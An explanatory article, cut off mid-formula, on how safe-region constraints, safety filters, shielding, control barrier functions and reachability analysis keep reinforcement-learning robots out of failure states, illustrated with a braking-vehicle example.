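# Safe-region constraints in reinforcement learning: why they fit robotics better than healthcare, education or inventory control

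## What a safe region is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. It produced the programs that beat the best human players at Go, and researchers now apply it to data-centre cooling, robot control and medical treatment. The score measures success at a task, and nothing in the method itself prevents the program from doing damage while pursuing a high score. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to prevent that damage. One of its most common tools is the safe region, a set of situations that engineers specify and forbid the program to leave.

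### Learning by trial

A vehicle drives along a straight track that ends at a wall, with a parking bay just in front of the wall. The *agent* is the program that controls the vehicle. At each step it receives a description of its situation, the *state*, which here is the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v towards it in metres per second. All possible pairs of d and v make up the *state space*. The agent chooses an *action* (brake, coast or accelerate), the vehicle moves, and the agent receives the new state and a *reward*, a number the designers assign to what just happened. They might give one point for every metre closer to the bay and take off one point for every second that passes and 100 for hitting the wall. One run from the starting line to the bay or the wall is an *episode*.

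What the agent learns is a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state. (The rule may involve chance, such as braking nine times out of ten.) To compare policies, researchers use the *value function*, the total reward expected from a state when the agent follows a given policy afterwards:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in state s and following policy π

Here rₜ is the reward t steps later, E is the average over everything left to chance, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A related function gives the value of taking a particular first action in a state. A state's value depends on the policy. At 20 m from the wall and 8 m/s, the value is high if the policy starts to brake at 10 m and very low if it never brakes.

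At the start the agent does not know how the brakes respond. It learns this by *exploration*, trying actions whose results are uncertain. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with exploitation, in which the agent takes the best action it knows so far. The agent earns the most reward by starting to brake at the last point where it can still stop in time, and the crude way to find that point is to brake a little later in each episode until the vehicle hits the wall.

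In a simulator, an agent can learn which states are unsafe by visiting them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that no outcome there is unacceptable, because the worst that can happen is a restart. On a real task, the agent has to learn about unsafe states without visiting them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of robot helicopters that run into the ground, and adds that a bad action may also leave an agent intact but stuck in states it cannot get out of. More sophisticated exploration may be more dangerous than random actions, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can end up in a much worse state.

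The 100-point penalty does not guarantee safety. The agent has to crash to learn about it, and even then it can accept a higher risk of crashing in exchange for more reward. If braking later saves one second and adds half a percentage point to the chance of a crash, the policy gains one point and loses half a point on average, so braking late scores higher. Könighofer and colleagues point out that even an agent that has finished exploring and always takes the action it rates best can choose an unsafe one.

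A flat prohibition on leaving a region is therefore appealing, and it has a good reputation for machines like this vehicle. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe constraints on states as well suited to an autonomous robot in a hazardous place such as a disaster site. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider constraints that hold in every state essential for self-driving cars and robot manipulation. Researchers who want to use the same learning methods to treat patients, teach students or manage stock often define safety differently. *Safely Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning* (2021), with experiments on sepsis treatment, defines it as outperforming a conservative policy, up to a fixed allowance per episode. This definition compares policies and lists no forbidden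 states. The divide is not perfectly clean, since Wachi and colleagues also name medical treatment, along with planetary exploration, among the targets of methods that enforce a constraint at every step, but it is marked enough to need an explanation. Why a region defines safety well for a vehicle and poorly for a patient depends on what exactly a region can guarantee.

### Failure states and dead ends

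*Failure states* are states that count as harm in themselves. For the vehicle, they are all the pairs with d < 0, where it has hit the wall. (At d = 0, v = 0, the vehicle is parked with no room to spare, which is not a crash.) Engineers usually describe such sets with simple geometry. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses an interval for each state variable, or a convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that contains a set of points), and cuts out further boxes or hulls for obstacles.

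The safe region has to exclude more than the failure states. If it excluded only those, the vehicle would break no rule until the moment of impact, even when it could no longer avoid the crash. Suppose the brakes can take off at most 4 m/s in each second, that is, 4 m/s². From 8 m/s the vehicle needs two seconds to stop, at an average speed of 4 m/s, so it needs 8 m. If it is only 6 m from the wall, it has not crashed yet, but one second of full braking uses up all 6 m, and it hits the wall at 4 m/s. With gentler braking, it would hit the wall faster.

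A state like this one, where failure has not yet happened but can no longer be prevented, is a *dead end*. The idea has several names. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses the roboticists' term, inevitable collision state. Könighofer and colleagues call such states dangerous, as opposed to unsafe. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) uses "delayed danger" for an action that brings no penalty now but leads unavoidably to a later state where every action brings one. Racing drivers call it missing the braking point. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) built a driving assistant for a racing simulator and treat a car as having failed once it is off the track or touching another car. At a hairpin bend, an inexperienced driver often can no longer avoid leaving the track even though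 all four wheels are still on it.

Take away the dead ends as well as the failures, and what remains is the *maximal safe set*: all states from which some policy can keep the system out of the failure states for good. For the vehicle it has a simple formula. With maximum braking b, stopping from speed v takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which covers v²/(2b) metres. So a state with the vehicle moving towards the wall belongs to the maximal safe set exactly when

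d ≥ v²/(2b)

The square makes speed expensive. At 16 m/s the vehicle needs 32 m, four times as much as at 8 m/s.

No use of the pedals can rescue a vehicle on the wrong side of this line. The margin m = d − v²/(2b) is the room that would be left in front of the wall if full braking began now. When the vehicle brakes at rate a, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed at rate a, so the margin changes at the rate −v(1 − a/b). Since a can never exceed b, this rate is never positive while the vehicle approaches the wall. Full braking holds the margin constant, and anything less reduces it. A negative margin therefore stays negative until the crash, while a vehicle with a margin of zero or more can maintain it by braking fully. Derajić uses the same example of a wall and a braking limit, and also counts as safe every state in which the robot stands still or moves away from the wall, at any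 distance.

Whether a state is in the set depends only on what some policy could achieve from that state onwards, not on the agent's actual policy or how the vehicle got there.

The *safe region* is the set of states in which the designers require the agent to stay, and it can be smaller than the maximal safe set. On a wet track, for example, they might plan for braking of 2 m/s² and require d ≥ v²/4, which means 16 m at 8 m/s instead of 8 m. A usable region must be closed, meaning that from every state inside it, at least one available action leads to another state inside it. The rule "stay at least 5 m from the wall and below 9 m/s" doesn't define such a region, because a vehicle at 5 m and 8 m/s obeys the rule but can't avoid breaking it. Control theorists call a closed region controlled invariant. Every controlled invariant set that contains no failure states lies within the maximal safe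 set, which is what makes that set maximal.

### How to compute the maximal safe set

For most systems, nobody can write down a formula like v²/(2b), but there is a short, general procedure for finding the safe region. It starts with all states that are not failures and removes every state from which every action leads out of the current set. Some of the remaining states may have depended on the ones just removed, so the procedure repeats this step until a round removes nothing.

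In symbols, let S₀ be the set of all non-failure states and f(s, a) the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Each round computes

Sₖ₊₁ = { s in Sₖ : f(s, a) is in Sₖ for at least one action a }

A simplified vehicle illustrates the procedure. The agent acts once per second, the speed can be 0, 4, 8 or 12 m/s, and each action changes the speed by 4 m/s or leaves it unchanged. One second of braking covers 10 m from 12 m/s, 6 m from 8 m/s and 2 m from 4 m/s. The table gives the smallest distance from the wall, in metres, at which a state is still in the set.

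| Speed (m/s) | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 10 | 16 | 18 |

Round 1 keeps the state "6 m from the wall, moving at 8 m/s" because one second of braking brings the vehicle exactly to the wall. But the vehicle arrives there at 4 m/s, and round 1 has already removed the state "at the wall, moving at 4 m/s", so round 2 removes the earlier state too. Each round in effect checks one more second ahead, and the procedure stops when a round changes nothing. Here that is the fourth round, and the last column matches v²/(2b) in every row.

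Oh and colleagues give a version that also records how safe each state is. Let g(s) be a safety margin that is negative in the failure states, such as the distance d. The safety value function is the solution of

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

and the maximal safe set consists of the states with V(s) ≥ 0. It shares its name and its recursive form with the ordinary value function but measures something different. The ordinary one adds up rewards under a given policy, whereas this one is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent acts as safely as it can. For the vehicle at 6 m and 8 m/s it comes to −2: even with the best braking, stopping would take 2 m more than there are.

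So far, every action has had one certain result, but wind, other drivers and worn brakes make results uncertain. The cautious approach is to treat the environment as an opponent and discard a state if the environment can respond to every available action in a way that leads out of the set. Könighofer and colleagues do this for a delivery drone on a grid of city blocks, where wind can push it diagonally. Instead of discarding states from the safe set, they start with the cells occupied by buildings and add dangerous cells until there are no more to add. A cell diagonally below a building is dangerous if the wind can turn both a flight north and a flight east into a collision. Some cells three moves from the nearest building are also dangerous.

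The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of states and the connections between them, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 states for the vehicle, which has two variables, and a trillion for a robot with six. Könighofer and colleagues say current exact methods can handle up to billions of states, and much of the work on larger robots, including Derajić's, trains neural networks to approximate the answer. The procedure also requires a known f. The agent in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* is told from the start which actions are immediately harmful but not where actions lead, so it has to learn the closed set while staying inside it.

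### Three strengths of promise

Definitions of "stay in the region" differ considerably in how strict they are. In the notation used here, S is the safe region, sₜ is the state at step t, and H is the number of steps in an episode.

The strictest reading is that the agent never leaves:

sₜ ∈ S at every step t

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, write this as h(sₜ) ≤ 0 for all t, where h is zero or negative inside the region and positive outside it. For the vehicle, h could be v²/(2b) − d. Collision avoidance fits this reading, and so does an example from Zhao and colleagues, in which a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. One violation breaks the glass, even if the robot's average over many glasses is good.

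Real sensors are noisy and real surfaces slippery, so a designer may only be able to limit the chance that the agent leaves at all during an episode:

P( sₜ ∉ S for at least one t ≤ H ) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.01, at most one episode in a hundred contains a departure of any length. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning using Entropy Regularizer*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026) use a similar condition, which they call p-safety, in which the probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching the goal is at most p. In their model, an unsafe state need not end the episode. A robot can stray and correct itself, and a patient can have a reversible setback during treatment.

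A third reading limits how many steps the agent spends outside the region on average. If N is the number of steps in an episode with sₜ ∉ S, the requirement is

E[N] ≤ ξ

where ξ is a limit that the designers choose. This is in fact how Wachi and colleagues define the state constraint that they recommend for robots in hazardous places, apart from a discount factor. Its attraction is practical. An expected count is a sum over steps, just like the total reward, so the usual learning algorithms can handle it, while a limit on the probability of ever leaving is hard to optimise directly. Some researchers therefore impose the limit on the expected count in order to get the limit on the probability.

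They can do so because E[N] is never smaller than the probability of leaving. In an episode where the agent stays inside, N is 0. In an episode where it leaves, N is at least 1. So N is always at least as large as a marker that equals 1 if the agent leaves and 0 if it does not, and the average of that marker is precisely the probability of leaving:

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

If the average number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.01, then at most one episode in a hundred contains an unsafe step. Wachi and colleagues prove the same inequality by adding up the probabilities of being outside the safe region at each step.

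How loose the inequality is depends on what happens after the agent leaves the region. If the first unsafe step ends the episode, as a crash does, N can only be 0 or 1 and the two sides are equal. If the agent can stay outside, they may differ widely. A policy that leaves in one episode out of a thousand and then stays out for 500 steps has a probability of 0.001 and an expected count of 0.5. A limit of ξ = 1 does not guarantee that any episode is safe, since it permits one unsafe step in every episode. Zhang and colleagues criticize limits on expected totals in general because the agent can violate the constraint at particular steps and still keep its total below the threshold. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) raises the same problem for clinical use, where such a limit may not be enough if a rare violation is severe. The three readings agree only when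 the limit is zero, because a count that can never be negative has an average of zero only if the agent stays inside with probability one.

Wachi and colleagues allow a discount factor γ in their definition, so that an unsafe step at time t counts only γᵗ, but their proof holds only when γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, one unsafe step at time 500 counts 0.0066, so even a policy that is certain to crash at that step satisfies a limit of 0.01.

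Each of these guarantees must also specify when it takes effect. Zhao and colleagues sort methods by whether the constraint holds during training or only after learning has converged on a final policy. A method of the second kind may crash any number of vehicles during training, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Guarantees that hold during training require prior knowledge of the system or a starting policy already known to be safe, and usually a component that checks each action before the vehicle carries it out.

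### How small risks add up

A limit on the risk of each step is much weaker than a limit on the risk of a whole episode. If the vehicle has a 0.001 chance of leaving the region at every step, whatever has happened before, its chance of staying inside for 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it has about a 63% chance of leaving at least once. At ten decisions per second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes.

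To reduce the risk over the whole 1,000-step episode to 1%, the risk per step has to fall from 0.001 to about 0.00001. At that level the expected count is close to the true probability, since 1,000 steps at 0.00001 each give 0.01 and the true probability is 0.00995. At 0.001 per step the same sum gives 1, which is useless as an upper bound because no probability can exceed 1.

Risk adds up even in short episodes. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that makes four decisions, each between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of ending badly. A 10% limit for the whole episode allows the risky action once. An agent that takes it all four times, because each risk alone is within the limit, comes to harm in 34% of episodes.

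If an agent has a fixed risk of leaving the safe region at each step, however small, it is certain to leave eventually if it runs for an unlimited time. A designer who allows some risk and sets no time limit must therefore either forbid nearly every action or give no guarantee of safety. Könighofer and colleagues instead measure the risk over a limited number of steps, which they suggest basing on the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs.

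## How a learning agent is kept inside the region

An agent that explores will sooner or later propose an action that leads out of the safe region. Even after training, its policy is usually a neural network too complicated to check in every state. Engineers therefore often put a *safety filter* between the agent and the machine, a component that checks each proposed action and changes any that would leave the region.

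### Checking each action

At every step the agent proposes an action, and the filter uses a model of the system to predict what would follow. If some policy could still keep the system safe afterwards, the filter lets the action through unchanged. Otherwise it alters or replaces the action.

The simplified vehicle from the previous section acts once per second. To be in the safe region, it needs 2 m of room at 4 m/s, 8 m at 8 m/s and 18 m at 12 m/s. If it is 20 m from the wall at 8 m/s and the agent proposes to accelerate, one second later it would be 10 m from the wall at 12 m/s. It could then no longer stop in time, so the filter rejects the proposal even though the vehicle would not yet have hit the wall. Coasting passes because it leads to 12 m at 8 m/s. From 15 m at the same speed, coasting would leave only 7 m, less than the 8 m it needs, so braking is the only action left. Because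 the region is closed, at least one action always passes.

Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, see the main attraction of safety filters as separating safety from performance. The agent can pursue reward by any method, and the filter overrides it as little as possible. The same filter can supervise a neural network, a conventional controller or a human driver. Derajić points out, though, that the filter's guarantee is only as reliable as the model, the assumptions about uncertainty and the safe set it is based on. The main types of filter differ in how they establish that the system can still be kept safe.

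### Switching to a backup policy

The most direct way to keep an agent inside the region is *shielding* with a backup policy, a trusted policy that takes over when needed. Goodall and Belardinelli, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, trace shielding in reinforcement learning to Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), who checked actions against formal logic rules in systems with discrete states. Later researchers combined shielding with backup policies for machines that move continuously.

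Here the engineers supply a backup policy and a small set of states that this policy never leaves, so nobody has to compute the maximal safe set. For the vehicle, the backup policy could be full braking, and the small set could contain every state in which the vehicle stands still in front of the wall. To check a proposed action, the filter simulates it for one step and then simulates the backup policy for up to N steps. The action passes if the simulated vehicle avoids all failure states and ends up in the small set. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

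This works because the filter passes an action only after finding a complete way back. If the next proposal fails the check, the backup policy carries out the way back that the filter found one step earlier. So if the vehicle starts in the small set and the model is correct, it always has a way back. This is true however the agent chooses its actions, so engineers only have to analyse the backup policy, which can be as simple as a linear formula.

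A small N makes the filter needlessly strict. If the filter simulates only two seconds of braking, it rejects every action that leaves the vehicle at 12 m/s, even with 100 m of free track ahead, because stopping from that speed takes three seconds. A larger N permits more actions but lengthens the computation, which the filter has to repeat at every decision.

### Control barrier functions

Switching is abrupt, since the agent's action either passes or disappears. A *control barrier function* lets the filter make the smallest correction that is enough. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

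dh/dt ≥ −k·h

Here k is a positive constant that the designers choose. Under the rule, h can fall quickly far from the edge but cannot fall at all at the edge. If the rule holds at every moment, h after t seconds is at least h(0)·e^(−kt), so if h starts positive, it never reaches zero.

For the vehicle, the margin from the previous section serves as the barrier function:

h = d − v²/(2b)

Let u be the acceleration, with negative values for braking. The margin's rate of change is then

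dh/dt = −v(1 + u/b)

With b = 4 m/s² and k = 1 per second, the rule is dh/dt ≥ −h. At d = 12 m and v = 8 m/s, h is 12 − 8 = 4, and dh/dt is −8 − 2u. The rule requires −8 − 2u ≥ −4, or u ≤ −2, so the vehicle has to brake with at least half its full force. If the agent proposes −3 m/s², the filter leaves the action alone. If it proposes to coast or accelerate, the filter changes the action to −2 m/s², the nearest value that satisfies the rule.

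The same calculation at other distances shows how the filter phases in the brakes at 8 m/s:

| Distance to the wall (m) | h (m) | Highest acceleration the filter allows (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | −2 |
| 10 | 2 | −3 |
| 8 | 0 | −4 |

The constant k sets how early this happens. With k = 2 the vehicle may still coast at 12 m, while with k = 0.5 it has to brake at 3 m/s² there. Choi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between restrictiveness and short-sightedness. A very large k leaves the agent free almost up to the edge, which is risky on a real computer. At 8 m/s, coasting uses up 0.8 m of margin in a tenth of a second, so a filter that acts ten times per second and intervenes only when half a metre is left does so too late.

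A car that can steer as well as brake has many ways to satisfy the rule. The filter then looks for the command closest to the agent's:

minimise ½‖u − u_agent‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −k·h

For most robots, the commands enter the equations of motion linearly. The rule is then a linear inequality in u, and a computer can solve the problem within each control step.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The formula for h was easy to find because the vehicle moves along a line. For a machine with more complicated motion, *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the function instead. The result is the safety value function V from the previous section, now in continuous time. Let c(s) be the present margin, such as the distance d. If f(s, u) is the rate at which the state changes under command u, and ∇V collects the slopes of V in each state variable, V satisfies

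min{ max over u of ∇V(s)·f(s, u), c(s) − V(s) } = 0

The first term means that the best command can keep V from falling, and the second means that V never exceeds the present margin c. Where V is below c, the worst moment is still to come, and the best command holds V constant.

For the vehicle, the function V = d − v²/(2b) satisfies this equation. The best command is full braking, u = −b, which makes the first term −v(1 − 1) = 0. The second term is v²/(2b), which is positive while the vehicle approaches the wall, so the smaller of the two is zero. The barrier function above is therefore the Hamilton-Jacobi value function, and its region is the maximal safe set. Any other valid barrier function gives the same region or a smaller one.

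In practice, a solver divides the state space into a grid, sets V equal to c everywhere and works backwards in small time steps until V stops changing. It again treats wind and other agents as an opponent. In Derajić's formulation, the opponent can react to the controller's command at each moment but cannot foresee later commands.

A filter can leave the agent alone while V is well above zero and apply the best evasive action when V gets close to zero, or it can use V as a barrier function. Derajić shows that V satisfies the barrier rule throughout the maximal safe set for every positive k, wherever V has a well-defined slope. V may not have one where two evasive manoeuvres are equally good, such as passing a pillar on the left or right.

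Grid solvers can usually handle only five or six state variables and need seconds to minutes for a single layout of obstacles. A robot in an unfamiliar building would need a new solution after every scan. Derajić therefore solved many layouts in advance and trained neural networks on the results. The networks learn only a non-negative correction, which the filter subtracts from the measured distance, so no network error can make the filter treat a detected obstacle as free space. If the network underestimates the correction, however, the filter can still treat a dead end as safe. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) describes barrier functions as the usual way to avoid the heavy computation, though the resulting region may be smaller.

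All these constructions require prior knowledge, though of different kinds:

| Construction | Model of the system | Disturbances | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to a backup policy | Good enough to predict N steps | Bounds or probabilities for those steps | A backup policy and a set it never leaves |
| Control barrier function | Effect of each command on the state at each moment | Worst case at each moment | A function h whose rule the machine can always satisfy |
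| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Motion and limits of the machine in the whole state space | Worst case over the whole future | The failure states |

The system must also start inside the region.

### Wrong models and bad barrier functions

If the model is wrong, the filter can compute a positive safety margin and still fail to prevent a crash. Suppose the track is icy and the brakes deliver only 2 m/s², but the filter's model still uses 4 m/s². At 12 m from the wall and 8 m/s, the filter computes a margin of 4 m. The vehicle actually needs 16 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid the wall. The rule requires braking at 2 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver, and the vehicle hits the wall at 4 m/s.

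A plausible barrier function can fail even when the model is right. The simplest candidate is the distance to the wall, h = d. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter cannot directly control whether the rule holds. At 12 m/s and with k = 1, the rule −12 ≥ −d holds until the vehicle is 12 m from the wall, but the vehicle needs 18 m to stop.

The standard remedy is to apply the rule twice. Engineers define a second function h₂ = dh/dt + h, which for the vehicle is d − v, and require dh₂/dt ≥ −h₂. This gives u ≤ d − 2v, so the rule constrains the acceleration again. But at 20 m and 16 m/s, where both functions are positive, the filter would have to brake at 12 m/s², three times what the brakes can do. The safety theorem that Choi and colleagues use for this construction sets no limit on the size of the command. Real actuators have limits, so engineers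 have to check separately that the machine can always obey the rule.

When no available command satisfies the rule, the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. Derajić describes the usual fix, which is to allow violations but penalise them. The filter then always returns a command, but the guarantee doesn't hold while the rule is being violated. The filter also often violates the rule slightly when the machine could obey it. For example, if the agent chooses to coast at 12 m and 8 m/s, and the penalty is ten times the squared violation, the filter brakes at 1.975 m/s² instead of the required 2.

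Choi and colleagues found that a filter can keep h positive forever while other variables, which h does not constrain, grow without limit. For example, suppose a cart is balancing a pole, the safe region limits only how far the pole may lean forward, say to 5 degrees, and the agent does nothing to straighten it. To hold the pole at that angle, the filter has to keep accelerating the cart at about 0.86 m/s². After a minute the pole still leans by 5 degrees, but the cart is travelling at more than 50 m/s. Choi and colleagues derive conditions under which the remaining variables stay bounded. One of their results holds only if h is allowed to fall fast enough, so choosing a small k out of caution does not necessarily make the whole system safer. They also mention deadlocks, in which the filter stops the machine before it reaches its goal.

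### Regions learned from data

If engineers do not know the dynamics well, they can start with a small region and let the agent enlarge it. Suppose they know only that the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s². At 8 m/s, the vehicle then has to keep 16 m of room to stop. It can test its brakes without risk within that region. If the measurements show that the brakes deliver at least 3.5 m/s², the required room shrinks to about 9.1 m.

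A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every point, makes this systematic. The margins are small near existing measurements and larger further away. The filter adds a state to the region only if the worst case within the margin is safe. New measurements near the edge narrow the margins, which allows the region to grow. Turchetta and colleagues (2016) developed a method of this kind for systems with a finite number of states. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) handled continuous states with a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that must fall as the system settles. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, point out that Berkenkamp's method needs a manual reset of the system at every time step and a grid of states to compute the region. They also consider the finite-state methods hard to scale up.

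Goodall and Belardinelli use Gaussian processes to predict where a backup policy would lead. They assume a linear backup policy, a set of states that this policy never leaves, bounds on the disturbances and a known level of sensor noise. The shield learns the dynamics and, for each proposed action, predicts the possible states over the following steps as a series of growing ellipsoids. It allows the action if all the ellipsoids avoid the failure states and the last one lies inside the set that the backup policy never leaves. The agent trains on short simulated runs inside the learned model, where a crash does no harm.

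Calculating the ellipsoids directly avoids a great deal of sampling. A method that simulates random runs would need about 46,000 of them for every check to certify a risk of 0.0001 per step with 99% confidence. The direct calculation assumes that the cloud keeps a Gaussian shape. In the obstacle tasks, the researchers' own tests reject that assumption at nearly every step after the tenth, although tests with 5,000 samples also detect small deviations.

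Their ten simulated tasks include pole balancing, driving an underpowered car up a hill, steering around obstacles and keeping to a speed limit. At the end of training, the shielded agent stayed safe in every evaluated episode of all ten tasks. Among the methods that were equally safe, it earned the highest reward in five tasks and tied for the highest in two. The researchers also tested two shields that had exact knowledge of the dynamics, without noise, and two methods that limited only the expected total of violations. One of the latter two earned a reward of 34.2 in an obstacle task, compared with 22.9 for the shielded agent, but it violated the constraint in every episode.

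The perfect safety record excludes violations early in training, when the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates were still inaccurate. The proof applies only once those estimates are reliable. Even then, it guarantees only a 90% to 99% probability of staying safe for a whole episode, depending on the task, because the small risks at each step add up.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables, the shielded agent was perfectly safe and earned 1,000 points, but the shield had overridden it at every step. The backup policy kept the robot upright and collected the full bonus for not falling, so the score does not measure what the agent had learned. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant overriding to the small set they could verify for the backup policy, and regard finding larger sets for such robots as an open challenge.

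### Conservative policies from simulators and past data

A backup policy that only brakes or stands still does little to help the agent with its task. Wendl and colleagues instead use a cautious policy that already performs the task, though not very well. Engineers can train one in an imperfect simulator or on recorded data. The method, SOOPER, lets the agent act until continuing might become too dangerous, then switches to the cautious policy.

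SOOPER does not enforce a region in the strict sense. It limits the expected total cost of an episode, where collisions and other undesirable events each carry a cost. At step t the agent's action passes if

C + γᵗ·Q(s, a) < B

C is the cost so far, B is the budget for the episode, and γ is the discount factor. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a now and following the cautious policy afterwards. It includes an extra amount wherever the learned model is uncertain. Ignoring the discount, a run with a budget of 10 that has cost 4 so far can continue as long as the estimated further cost stays below 6. The same action in the same state may therefore pass early in an episode and fail later.

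The agent also learns when to avoid the handover. In its simulated training runs, an episode ends wherever the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. This encourages the agent to find routes that earn more than the cautious policy would, without triggering a handover.

The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on. It stayed within the budget throughout learning in all five, and matched or outperformed every other method that did so. In a separate navigation task, a method that used a hand-written braking policy as its backup also stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

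SOOPER was also tested on a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a policy trained in a simple simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward over five repetitions and stayed within the cost limit throughout. In a second test, the cautious starting policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the limit.

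These machines learned in the real world, which makes them stronger evidence than another simulation. But the cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch used up little of the budget, and the reported costs are averages. The tests therefore show that the car kept expected damage low while it learned, but not that it never touched a tyre. Wendl and colleagues list as future work high-probability constraints on particular states, which would be closer to a safe region.

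### Good states the agent never finds

With any filter of this kind, the agent never discovers a good state if every route to it passes through states that the filter cannot certify as safe. For example, a delivery robot could save ten minutes by crossing a footbridge, but if nothing it can measure from the bank shows whether the bridge will hold, the filter stops it from crossing in every episode, even if the bridge is sound. The vehicle, by contrast, could enlarge its region because braking at low speed provides information about braking at higher speed.

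In one of Goodall and Belardinelli's pole-balancing tasks, the agent earned reward only for reaching a target velocity, and the safety constraint was to keep the pole up. The agent earned 30.7 with a shield that learned the dynamics and 65.1 with a shield that had the exact dynamics, and it was just as safe with the second. The comparison is rough because the second shield faced no noise and results varied widely between runs, but it suggests that the agent with the learned shield missed some reward it could have earned safely.

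Wendl and colleagues give the agent a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, even if the expected reward there is low. Without the bonus, the agent might settle for the best policy it can already certify and never collect the data needed to certify a better one. They prove that, with the bonus, the average shortfall against the best policy within the budget shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, so that measurements in one place reduce uncertainty nearby, and a cautious policy that is safe from the start. The footbridge violates the smoothness assumption, so either someone has to inspect it or the designers have to accept the risk of letting the robot try it.

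## Why safe regions suit robots

The vehicle in front of the wall makes safe regions look easy. It knows its distance and speed, the wall never moves, and it can always brake. Many real drones, robot arms and cars resemble it in the ways that matter, which come down to five conditions:

1. Harm can be read off the state, so engineers can list the failure states.
2. The same boundary holds in every episode.
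3. From every state inside the region, some action keeps the system inside.
4. Engineers know the dynamics near the boundary, or can learn them without causing the harm that the region is meant to prevent.
5. Mistakes inside the region cost only performance, such as time or energy.

A safety filter relies on the list of failures, the safe action and the known dynamics. The other two conditions are that the same boundary is right in every case and that the agent can't do harm well inside it. If either fails, the agent can stay within the boundary and still hurt someone.

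### Harm that a sensor can measure

Drones, robot arms and cars do most of their damage by hitting things, and a collision happens at a location, which robots are good at measuring. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* puts the typical uncertainty about a robot arm's own position at 0.1 mm, which is small enough to ignore.

Falls are measurable too. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid robot (the Unitree G1) and a small drone (the Crazyflie) to stay within regions defined by a few physical limits:

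| Task | Safe region | Permitted chance of leaving it in a 10-second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, walking | Base (roughly the hips) at least 0.67 m high, sideways lean at most 20°, forward or backward lean at most 29°, centre of pressure within the area spanned by the feet | 10% |
| Humanoid, squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high | 10% |
| Humanoid, crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | 10% |
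| Drone, flying to a target | At least 0.1 m from every obstacle and from the edge of the arena | 5% |

The centre of pressure is the point where the ground in effect pushes back on the feet. When it reaches the edge of the area the feet span, the robot is about to tip over. A computer can check every entry in the table many times a second, so nobody has to judge whether the robot looks unsteady.

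### One boundary for every episode

The number of obstacles in the drone's arena changed between episodes, and some moved at random while others headed for the drone. The safe region could stay the same because it depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle. The humanoid is more complicated because its walking and crawling regions share no states, so a robot that does both needs a way to select the right one. But the task determines which region applies, and the engineers know the task in advance.

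Factories already use a region of this kind, with or without reinforcement learning. ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, covers it in the current standard for industrial robot cells, ISO 10218-2, under the name speed and separation monitoring. A binding annex deals with the minimum distance between a robot and a person. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), its formulas come from an older specification, ISO/TS 15066, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* quotes as

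Sₚ = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

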